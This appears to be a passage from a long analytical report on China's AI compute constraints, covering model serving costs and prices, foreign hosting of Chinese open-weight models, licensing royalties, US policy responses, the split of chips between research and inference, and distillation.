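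(562,000 − 87,000) / 87,000 ≈ 5.45, or 545%

DeepSeek called this cost-profit ratio theoretical. Its actual revenue was much lower because its website and app were free, it charged less for V3 than for R1, and it gave discounts at night. The calculation also leaves out the costs of staff, research and training. Even so, DeepSeek would have covered its server costs by selling 16% of the tokens, by value, at full price.

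By the same figures, the 131 servers that generated answers cost about $50,000 for the day, or $0.30 per million output tokens, when DeepSeek was charging $2.19. V4-Pro uses about a third more active weights than V3, so if everything else had stayed the same, it would cost $0.40, less than half its July price of $0.87. If chips rented for $4 an hour, the cost would be about $0.80, still below that price. DeepSeek could therefore charge $0.87 without a subsidy, even if all its chips were in use.

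The method puts the cost of Kimi K3 at $0.84, against a price of $15. The true cost is probably higher, since K3 is hard to run well on ordinary servers, but even five times the estimate would leave Moonshot a wide margin on output. Moonshot may be recovering its research costs or charging as much as customers will pay. It may also have set a high price because it had few chips available to serve the model.

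### Explaining a low price

Chinese models are priced below American ones partly because they are smaller. They are also weaker, and a weaker model usually sells for less whatever it costs to run. Jason put the leading Chinese models at 42 to 50 points on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability in March 2026 and the Western leaders at 52 to 58. Size does not explain the price differences among Chinese models, however. K3 activates about twice as many weights per token as V4-Pro but cost seventeen times as much.

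China's cheaper electricity, which Gordon mentions, can hardly matter much. A data-centre chip and its share of the cooling use perhaps 1.3 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is 13 cents of DeepSeek's $2 hourly cost. Halving the price of electricity would lower the total by about 3%. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. If he is right, local chips could cut costs a great deal, but only for companies that can get enough of them.

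Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026) attributes the price cuts of May 2026 to lower costs, citing unnamed experts who say the cuts reflect lasting technical gains rather than a short promotion. That fits the estimate for V4-Pro. The article also mentions an industry ministry notice on lowering the cost of compute for small businesses, so companies may also have had political reasons to cut prices.

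There is clear evidence that free consumer apps are subsidized. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that the Doubao app, with more than 200 million daily users, earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions. That is at most 0.005 yuan per user a day. Serving each user just 10,000 tokens a day at DeepSeek's 2025 cost would come to about 1.5 million yuan a day. ByteDance can pay for this out of its other businesses, and it has begun to earn more from AI. By November, three months after its launch, Doubao Work had business customers worth over 2 billion yuan a year, or about 5.5 million yuan a day.

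A subsidy makes a chip shortage harder to see. It increases demand, which raises the token count, and it removes the price signal that would normally show that chips are scarce. But ByteDance's free app for 200 million people uses chip time that the company could sell to paying customers. This suggests that ByteDance isn't desperately short of chips, though it may value the users more than the lost sales.

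Thin margins are more plausible for API sales, where Gordon says Chinese companies will give up profit to win customers. Company accounts are consistent with this but do not prove it. Zhipu's last adjusted annual loss before it listed its shares was more than three times its 2025 revenue of $106 million, but an annual loss includes research and training costs. A developer could earn a good profit on every token it sells and still lose money overall, and DeepSeek's 545% ratio is consistent with that.

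Publishing a model's weights increases competition. One executive told Gordon that anyone who hosts such a model has to pay only for chips and energy, while Anthropic also has to pay for research out of what it charges. If DeepSeek charged much more for V4-Pro than other hosts do, many customers would leave, including those it had too few chips to serve. So a Chinese developer of open-weight models may be unable to raise its price much during a shortage and may have to limit sales instead.

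Spare capacity is the remaining explanation, and the only one that would directly contradict the deployment argument. A company with idle chips gains from selling their time at almost any price above the cost of electricity, so it should welcome large new customers, offer discounts and have no reason to limit sales. DeepSeek's lower off-peak price is consistent with spare capacity at night, but not during the day. The doubling of average prices in 2026 is evidence against a general glut of chips. Because foreign prices rose too, the increase is weak evidence about whether US controls were the cause.

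The speed of Chinese services is some evidence of spare capacity. According to CAICT, the average Chinese model generated 78 tokens per second in August 2026, up from 38 in 2025, while typical foreign models generated 113. If servers had been getting more crowded, speeds should have fallen. But newer models and chips are also faster, and a company can keep its service fast for existing customers by turning away new ones.

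### When a low price means there are enough chips

The price per token doesn't show how many tokens a customer can buy. When demand exceeds supply, a seller can raise the price until enough customers leave, or keep it low and use caps or queues. A low price therefore suggests ample capacity only if customers don't face such limits. A high price can reflect either scarce chips or a model that people will pay more for.

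"Unlimited" has to mean that a new customer can buy a large quantity at the listed price during busy hours. ByteDance has the best claim to offering this. By June 2026 it had more than 200 corporate customers that each used over a trillion tokens a year, twice as many as six months earlier. But a trillion tokens a year is only 2.7 billion a day, which about six of the chips DeepSeek used in 2025 could process.

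The cheap plans sold by China's telecom companies fail the test. One Beijing customer told Xinhua that he paid about 60 yuan a month for an AI agent and 50 million tokens. That is at most 1.2 yuan per million tokens, the same as Doubao charges for cached input, but he can't use more than the 50 million. Two or three of the most token-intensive coding tasks would use them up.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is the hardest case to judge because it was scarce at launch and then became much cheaper. If DeepSeek has since met all demand at the lower price, even in the afternoon, it probably has enough chips for the customers it attracts. That would be evidence against a shortage of inference capacity at one important company, provided the chips are in China.

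## Chinese open-weight models running on foreign chips

Many people who use a Chinese open-weight model never use a Chinese company's chips, because a foreign company runs the model on its own servers. A chip shortage in China therefore does not stop such models from spreading abroad. This is a problem for the deployment argument, and a better count of China's chips would not solve it.

### From download to paid service

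Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after launching the model on its own service. The files take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, according to the technology newsletter Interconnected. A hosting company downloads them once, loads them onto its servers with open-source software such as vLLM, and charges customers by the token. Few customers could host K3 themselves, because even a server with eight H200 chips has only about 1.1 terabytes of memory.

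DigitalOcean, Nebius and Novita sell access to V4-Pro. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models in its own product, and NVIDIA runs a trial service for K3. By late 2025, specialist American hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI were selling access to DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models. Many developers reach these hosts through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to a company running the chosen model. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers of the model there, most charging the same price as Moonshot.

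Under most earlier licences, the company hosting a model kept all the revenue from it. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators they had paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they used, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot AI's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only very large commercial users to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Its K3 licence kept that condition and added one for companies that sell access to the model.

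| Use of K3 | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| Internal use | No agreement and no display of the name |
| Selling access, with group revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | A separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Selling access, with lower revenue | No separate agreement |
| Building K3 into a feature of another product | "Kimi K3" on the screen if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
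| Passing requests to another host | No separate agreement |

The $20 million includes everything the company and its affiliates earn, from K3 or not. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that sells access to models exceeds it. A company above the threshold also needs the agreement for any other commercial use of K3, so Amazon would need one even to build K3 into a shopping app. Customers of Moonshot-certified hosts are exempt from both conditions.

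Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. Outlook Business adds the parties had not settled how to audit token use or who could see the data. Sacra, a research company, says smaller platforms have already signed revenue-sharing agreements and describes the 30% as a negotiating position.

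At K3's list price, a 30% royalty would be $4.50 per million output tokens. Moonshot would earn $11 to $14 by selling those tokens directly, based on the earlier rough estimate that they cost it between $0.84 and $4.20 to generate. The royalty would bring in about a third to two-fifths as much without using any of Moonshot's chips. If Moonshot has no capacity to serve a customer, the royalty is all extra income.

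Other developers have also moved away from free commercial use. Exploring ChatGPT (2026), a newsletter, relays a Reuters report that Alibaba was preparing a revenue-sharing licence for Qwen3.8-Max. The blog BestHub links MiniMax's stricter licence to cheap coding plans from the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu. Those companies are Chinese, so a developer with few chips can lose sales to better-equipped hosts at home as well as abroad.

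### How widely Americans use the models

In one week of July 2026, Chinese models supplied 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter, Gordon reports. The marketplace's top five models by weekly use that month were all open-weight and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The Chinese share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to a CNBC investigation described by Park. Estimates for the summer of 2026 vary. CNBC gave a weekly peak of 46% on 7 July, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites 63% for the first week of that month.

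OpenRouter is small compared with the whole market. Fortune (2026) puts its traffic at over 20 trillion tokens a week, more than 60% of it for Chinese models. The Chinese models' share is about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, roughly a hundredth of what ByteDance alone reported in June. At 350 million tokens per chip per day, about 4,900 of DeepSeek's H800s could handle it. Even if all the traffic were for K3, it would need fewer than 15,000, less than 1% of the stock inside China. The OpenRouter figures are therefore poor evidence that foreign hosts relieve China of much inference work, though they are good evidence that developers like Chinese models.

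Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. If their tokens cost a tenth as much as those from American models, 57% of the tokens would account for only 12% of spending. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese models spread.

Data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, suggests a much smaller shift. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's customers that bought AI in July paid for a platform serving open models, up from 4.5% in January. By comparison, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. But Ramp's figures may miss companies that download a free model and run it on ordinary rented servers.

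OpenRouter's leaderboard also ranks models without showing where the chips running them are. A request for a DeepSeek model may go to DeepSeek or to an American host. For eleven days, until 27 July, Moonshot was K3's only provider, so all foreign use of K3 added to the load on the chips Moonshot owned or rented. Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions during that period.

Several large American companies have described what they do with Chinese models:

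- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Replacing one of them would take six months, but the company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
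- Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the original.
- Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model for document review that it previously did with Anthropic's Claude.
- Harvey, a legal technology company, trained its Tenet model further from Kimi K3 and says it beats both K3 and leading American models on complex legal tasks.
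- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and GLM models.

This kind of use can take very little compute. If each of Airbnb's exchanges and summaries took 10,000 tokens, the total would be 3.3 billion tokens a day, which about ten of DeepSeek's chips could process in early 2025. A Chinese company could easily find that many, so Airbnb probably uses American servers more for privacy and control than because of a shortage in China.

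### What China gains from foreign hosting

Publishing weights can bring a developer attention, customers and recruits. Interconnected notes that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Alibaba published weights to win cloud customers, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to get outside developers to build on its models.

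Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that adoption also improves the models, because outsiders modify them and this attracts more users. By March 2026, Hugging Face had over 100,000 models derived from Qwen. If Chinese developers can learn from that work, foreign chips partly make up for China's shortage of compute for experiments, which would matter more to China than having foreigners run its models for chatbot users. But the number of derivatives is weak evidence that this is happening, since a derivative can be anything from serious research to a hobbyist's compressed copy. Companies like Harvey also have little reason to share their improvements. Chinese discoveries help American developers too, and Graylin expects most of these discoveries to reach US models quickly.

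Sources disagree more about political influence. CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over countries that depend on it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls open release a deliberate state strategy for creating dependence. Graylin attributes open release mainly to competition between Chinese companies, though he accepts that the state can direct them when it wants to.

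The leverage would come mostly from future models. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing or the developer decides, so China cannot switch off Airbnb's assistant. But it could withhold the next version, and the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash's estimate of six months gives some idea of how much such dependence might disrupt one company.

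Foreign hosting brings in much less money than direct sales. DeepSeek's revenue was only about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report Nolan cites, but its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%. Each dollar of API sales lost to another host therefore costs DeepSeek about 83 cents of gross profit, unless DeepSeek lacked the capacity to serve those sales. The margin also supports the earlier estimate that DeepSeek's prices were well above its serving costs.

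Developers also lose information and control. A foreign host handles the customers' conversations, and Graylin says Chinese laboratories cannot track in detail how people use these copies. The laboratories therefore lose records that could help them train better agents. The host also decides how fast the service runs and which safeguards to apply. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

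An Nvidia chip in Texas running a Chinese model for Airbnb's customer service provides no computing power to Chinese factories or laboratories. It helps them indirectly if it serves a foreign customer who would otherwise use a Chinese company's servers, because that frees capacity on those servers. MiniMax could benefit substantially, since about 70% of its revenue comes from selling API access abroad. OpenRouter's traffic suggests that the benefit to China as a whole is small.

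Foreign hosts are even less useful to the Chinese army. IANS reports that a July tender for a military cyber training centre required DeepSeek's model, and that a second military project was to use four Chinese companies' models on an isolated network with no internet access. Such systems need chips inside China and are close to the military uses BIS named in 2022.

The objection therefore defeats the claim that a chip shortage in China limits how far Chinese models can spread abroad. It is much weaker against the claims about service inside China, experiments, and agents working for Chinese organisations. Foreign hosting also depends on Chinese developers continuing to produce models worth hosting, which takes compute for experiments and training. If the controls slowed those developers, as the older view predicts, Chinese models would eventually lose users abroad too.

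### Publishing or withholding the weights

A developer short of chips might publish its model's weights because it cannot serve everyone, or keep them private because it needs the revenue to buy more chips. The choice depends on whether other hosts have to pay the developer to run the model.

Suppose customers want 100 million output tokens at $15 per million, and generating them costs the developer $3 per million. One developer has enough chips for 40 million of those tokens and another for all 100 million. If the developer publishes the weights, other hosts serve whatever the first developer cannot, or take half of the second developer's customers. If hosting is free of royalties, competition pushes the price down to $6. With these invented numbers, the developers' profits are:

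| Choice | Chips for 40 million tokens | Chips for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights | $480 | $1,200 |
| Publish, with a 30% royalty | $750 | $825 |
| Publish, with no royalty | $120 | $150 |

A developer short of chips does best by publishing its model weights and charging a royalty, while one with plenty of chips does best by keeping the weights private. Publishing without a royalty is the worst choice for both, so a chip shortage alone does not explain why Chinese companies release so many models for free. Free releases make more sense as a way to attract attention, recruits or customers for other products.

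Two releases in autumn 2026 fit this pattern. Moonshot, which had recently run short of serving capacity, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release the next day.

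Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and withheld the weights. It offered the model only through its own services, at $1.50 per million input tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

But Alibaba may have returned to its usual practice of keeping the weights of its Max models private. Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier open flagships, but *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, says that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model with public weights. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. It did face shortages, though, as its warning about expansion later that month showed.

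Moonshot's timing and pricing also suggest that it was not only trying to relieve its servers. It withheld K3.1 Pro's weights for about twelve days, when interest was probably high, and charged a third less than for K3. A company mainly worried about overload would have published the weights on the first day and kept its price up. Tencent and Xiaomi are also counterexamples, since both are large, wealthy companies with open models in OpenRouter's top five. ByteDance, which keeps its main Doubao models closed, fits the theory better. A chip shortage probably gives a developer one more reason to publish and to charge other hosts, but it does not reliably predict what a company will do.

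### US moves against Chinese models

Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models by early December 2026, although officials had discussed it. In July Semafor relayed a report that they had weighed cutting off American access, and The Next Web says the Treasury secretary suggested blacklisting Moonshot. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts US exports to the organisations it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any developer to the list over allegations of copying American models. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases and support for American open models. Zhipu was already on the Entity List for other reasons, but Coinbase could still use Zhipu's published GLM models.

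Congress has also considered milder measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees went further in their November report. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. None of these recommendations has legal force on its own.

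Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of freely published weights, because downloading them could count as an exempt transfer of information. The K3 licence weakens this argument, because a cloud company that signs a contract with Moonshot and pays it a share of revenue is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, and the government has established powers to block such transactions. The licence lets Moonshot earn money from foreign chips, but it also makes it easier for Washington to stop American companies from hosting Moonshot's models.

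If Washington banned American hosting of Chinese models, some customers would switch to American models, and others might use hosts in other countries, such as Nebius in the Netherlands. The rest would have to use the Chinese developers' own servers. The reach of Chinese models abroad would then depend more on the chips those developers control, which would strengthen the deployment argument.

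## Dividing scarce chips between customers and experiments

A chip answering a customer's question cannot also test an idea for the next model, so a developer with few chips has to choose between the two uses. Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, described this choice at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said American companies put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute."

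Lin also thought that American compute might exceed China's by ten to a hundred times. The ratio was only four to eight in the earlier estimates of national serving capacity, but the gap in research compute could be much wider. If the United States has six times China's compute and uses half of it for research, while Chinese developers can spare only a tenth to a fifth of theirs, the United States has 15 to 30 times as much research compute.

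Giving experiments one more chip rarely means taking exactly one from customers. DeepSeek, for example, used spare servers for research at night. Chips also suit different work. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) guessed that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. If they are right, taking a Huawei chip away from customers would do little for a pre-training experiment. However, ByteDance was advertising for an engineer to speed up inference on Nvidia's software, so at least some chips that could do either job were serving customers.

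### Where the research money goes

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for a small part of research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), that had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. The last two columns apply the percentages to the totals.

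| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" covers experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. OpenAI spent about 41 times as much on it as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Zhipu. For final training runs, OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Zhipu. The gap was wider in experiments than in final training, as one would expect from Heim's argument.

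These shares are rough estimates. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations in each final run, then converted that number into dollars by assuming how busy the chips were and what they cost to rent. Much of MiniMax's figure depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Zhipu's total leaves out hardware it owned. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of computation is smaller than their share of spending.

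The start-ups' accounts seem to contradict Lin. By Epoch AI's figures, Zhipu spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters. (The research figure is slightly more than Denain and Wu give MiniMax for twelve months, so research compute is probably defined differently in the two counts.) Research took 95% of Zhipu's compute spending and 79% of MiniMax's, compared with about 60% at Anthropic, based on press reports. But Zhipu earned most of its money at the time by installing models on its customers' own machines, while Alibaba serves its cloud customers on its own chips.

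Zhipu came closer to Lin's position after its API sales grew sharply. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that API revenue reached 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026, with a gross margin of 24.6%, which implies serving costs of about 620 million yuan. Research and development spending, including salaries, grew by a third to 2.13 billion yuan. If compute made up the same five-sixths of that spending as a year earlier, serving took about a quarter of Zhipu's compute budget, up from a twentieth. Token use had grown more than fortyfold since the start of the year, but the cost of each token had fallen by about 80%.

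So serving customers did not reduce Zhipu's research in absolute terms. MiniMax's serving costs also rose quickly. 虎嗅网's *MiniMax与智谱上半年财报对比* (2026) gives MiniMax's half-year revenue as $116.6 million and its gross margin as 17.9%, which implies a cost of sales of about $96 million, though some of that may not be inference. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. A company that rents its chips can expand both serving and research as long as it has money and chips are available to rent.

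American labs make the same choice with far more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and inference. Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, nearly half the number of AI chips in China.

A laboratory can also save compute through its choice of research. Lin said that Qwen's smallest early model, with 1.8 billion parameters, began as an internal test model because the team lacked the resources to run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. Yicai reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told analysts in August that simply adding parameters brought limited returns when compute was limited. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and spent a month on more reinforcement learning. Zhipu says this raised the completion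 rate on coding tasks by more than 50%.

### Can researchers replace compute?

How much a shortage of experiment compute slows a laboratory depends on whether good researchers can make up for it, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

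Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for effective research effort, F:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is researchers' labour, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

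Their second version replaces K with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best models:

E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x accounts for learning from smaller trials. If trials a thousandth of full size reliably predict the full-size result, x is 1,000. Each near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as computation became cheaper, because training runs grew so fast. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

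Take a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute and equally many researchers. Whitfill and Wu report no value for γ, so suppose it is 0.5 and set the rival's inputs and output to 1. With σ at 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.612, and 0.1 to that power is 0.244:

F = (0.5 × 0.244 + 0.5 × 1)^1.63 ≈ 0.46

The laboratory does 46% as much effective research with 10% of the compute. When σ is zero, F equals the scarcer of the two inputs.

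| Laboratory with a tenth of the compute | Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Complements (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of researchers, same size of model | 46% | 10% |
| 2.5 times as many researchers, same size of model | 100% | 10% |
| Same number of researchers, training runs a tenth as large | 46% | 100% |

The 46% depends on the assumed weight, rising to 66% if γ is 0.3 and falling to 29% if γ is 0.7. Algorithms may also improve less than proportionally with research effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and that would reduce the loss in both columns.

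The middle row is plausible under the first estimate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. For the same wage bill, DeepSeek could hire roughly two to three times as many junior researchers, though the American companies probably attract the best candidates.

The bottom row shows that, under the second estimate, a laboratory can still run as many experiments relative to model size as its rival if it trains smaller models. The drawbacks are the smaller models themselves and learning less about what works at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs.

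Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, except for x, so the second model was almost bound to fit closely. It is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's later finding that final runs took only 10% to 23% of research and development spending. The first estimate uses better data but is less stable than it looks. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

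The elasticity will matter less if AI systems take over the research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI researchers add to L but run on inference chips. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips might then have a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the labour. Its F would therefore also be a tenth of its rival's, whatever σ is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists compute for experiments and compute for inference as separate possible bottlenecks.

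### The delays of November 2026

Of the two delays in the Reuters report of 26 November, Moonshot's is the better evidence about chips, but it is only a forecast that the company's release interval would at least double without foreign compute. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳威睿, 2026) reports that Moonshot has since cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That sum would have rented some 2,400 chips for a year at about $7 an hour each, roughly the November price for one of the newest Blackwell chips.

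Moonshot's forecast of a doubled interval, which means half the speed, is consistent with either estimate of σ because outsiders do not know how much of its compute is abroad. In the worked example, a laboratory slows down that much when it loses about 85% of its research compute if σ is 2.58, or half of it if σ is zero. Outsiders also cannot tell from the forecast whether the delay would come from experiments or from the final training run, which takes about twice as long on half as many chips. Moonshot may avoid some of this slowdown. Constantin (2026) says in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company has been renting more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

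Zhipu's delay is harder to blame on the new US rule, which was a week old when Reuters reported that the model was late. The rule could explain a further slip into 2027, but a model due in November should have been well into training before the rule appeared. Lack of money is also an unlikely cause, since Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion in July, enough to pay for more than six years of research at its recent rate of spending. It had also partly switched on a data centre of its own that uses Chinese chips. One of The Business Times' unnamed sources attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Washington and the American developers as clamping down at the same time, so release dates alone cannot separate the two causes.

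Chip scarcity may also lengthen a delay that began with distillation defences. A laboratory that can no longer copy a rival's answers has to find good ones by trial and error, which uses a great deal of inference. A laboratory with plenty of chips could do this more easily.

### Distillation and copied ideas

Distillation saves compute because the stronger model has already done the compute-intensive searching. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability to another model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 7.7×10^20 operations, or about 540 hours on a single H800 running at 40% of its peak. At $2 an hour, that costs about $1,100, not including the existing base model or the cost of R1's output.

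A Qwen model of that size, trained on R1's output, scored 94.3% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions it scored 62.1% to R1's 71.5%, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A laboratory still has to do its own reinforcement learning for its models to reason well in many settings.

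Chinese developers appear to have used distillation heavily. Anthropic has linked over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to MiniMax, and in September 2026 it linked more than 23 million to Moonshot. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as were needed in the R1 example. Moonshot denied in July that K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited its own architecture. By November it had reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A person familiar with the company said that defences against distillation had slowed its work.

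A company can copy a rival's ideas without access to its model. Once one company shows that something works, others can skip most of the failed attempts. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4×10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in effect at the Beijing summit that once a new approach exists, Chinese teams can do it better "with very few GPUs", and that their difficulty lies in finding the next one. He blamed the economic environment and a preference for safe problems, as well as limited compute.

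If only a tenth of OpenAI's research spending goes to final runs, a follower that already knew what to do could in principle match its results with a tenth of the compute. In practice, MiniMax and Zhipu still spent 77% and 88% of their research compute on work other than final runs. Denain and Wu expected followers to need less exploration than OpenAI. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation and Zhipu's hardly does, but estimates for three companies, with wide error margins, are not enough to settle the question.

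Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably cannot keep up at the frontier. American developers also read Chinese papers, and a lab that learns of an idea on release day still needs months to train its own model. Tang Jie said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening, but that this is hard to see because most American models are closed.

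Strong Chinese models are good evidence that a compute shortage has not stopped Chinese laboratories from following closely, but they do little to show that experiments are unimportant. Two explanations fit them equally well. Researchers may be able to make up for much of the missing compute. Alternatively, they may not be able to, and the laboratories may have used the results of experiments that others paid for, while running some of their own on Nvidia chips abroad. If defences against distillation work and the laboratories lose access to the chips abroad, the first explanation implies that Chinese models will stay a few months behind, and the second implies that they will fall further behind with each release.

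## Converting capacity into AI workers

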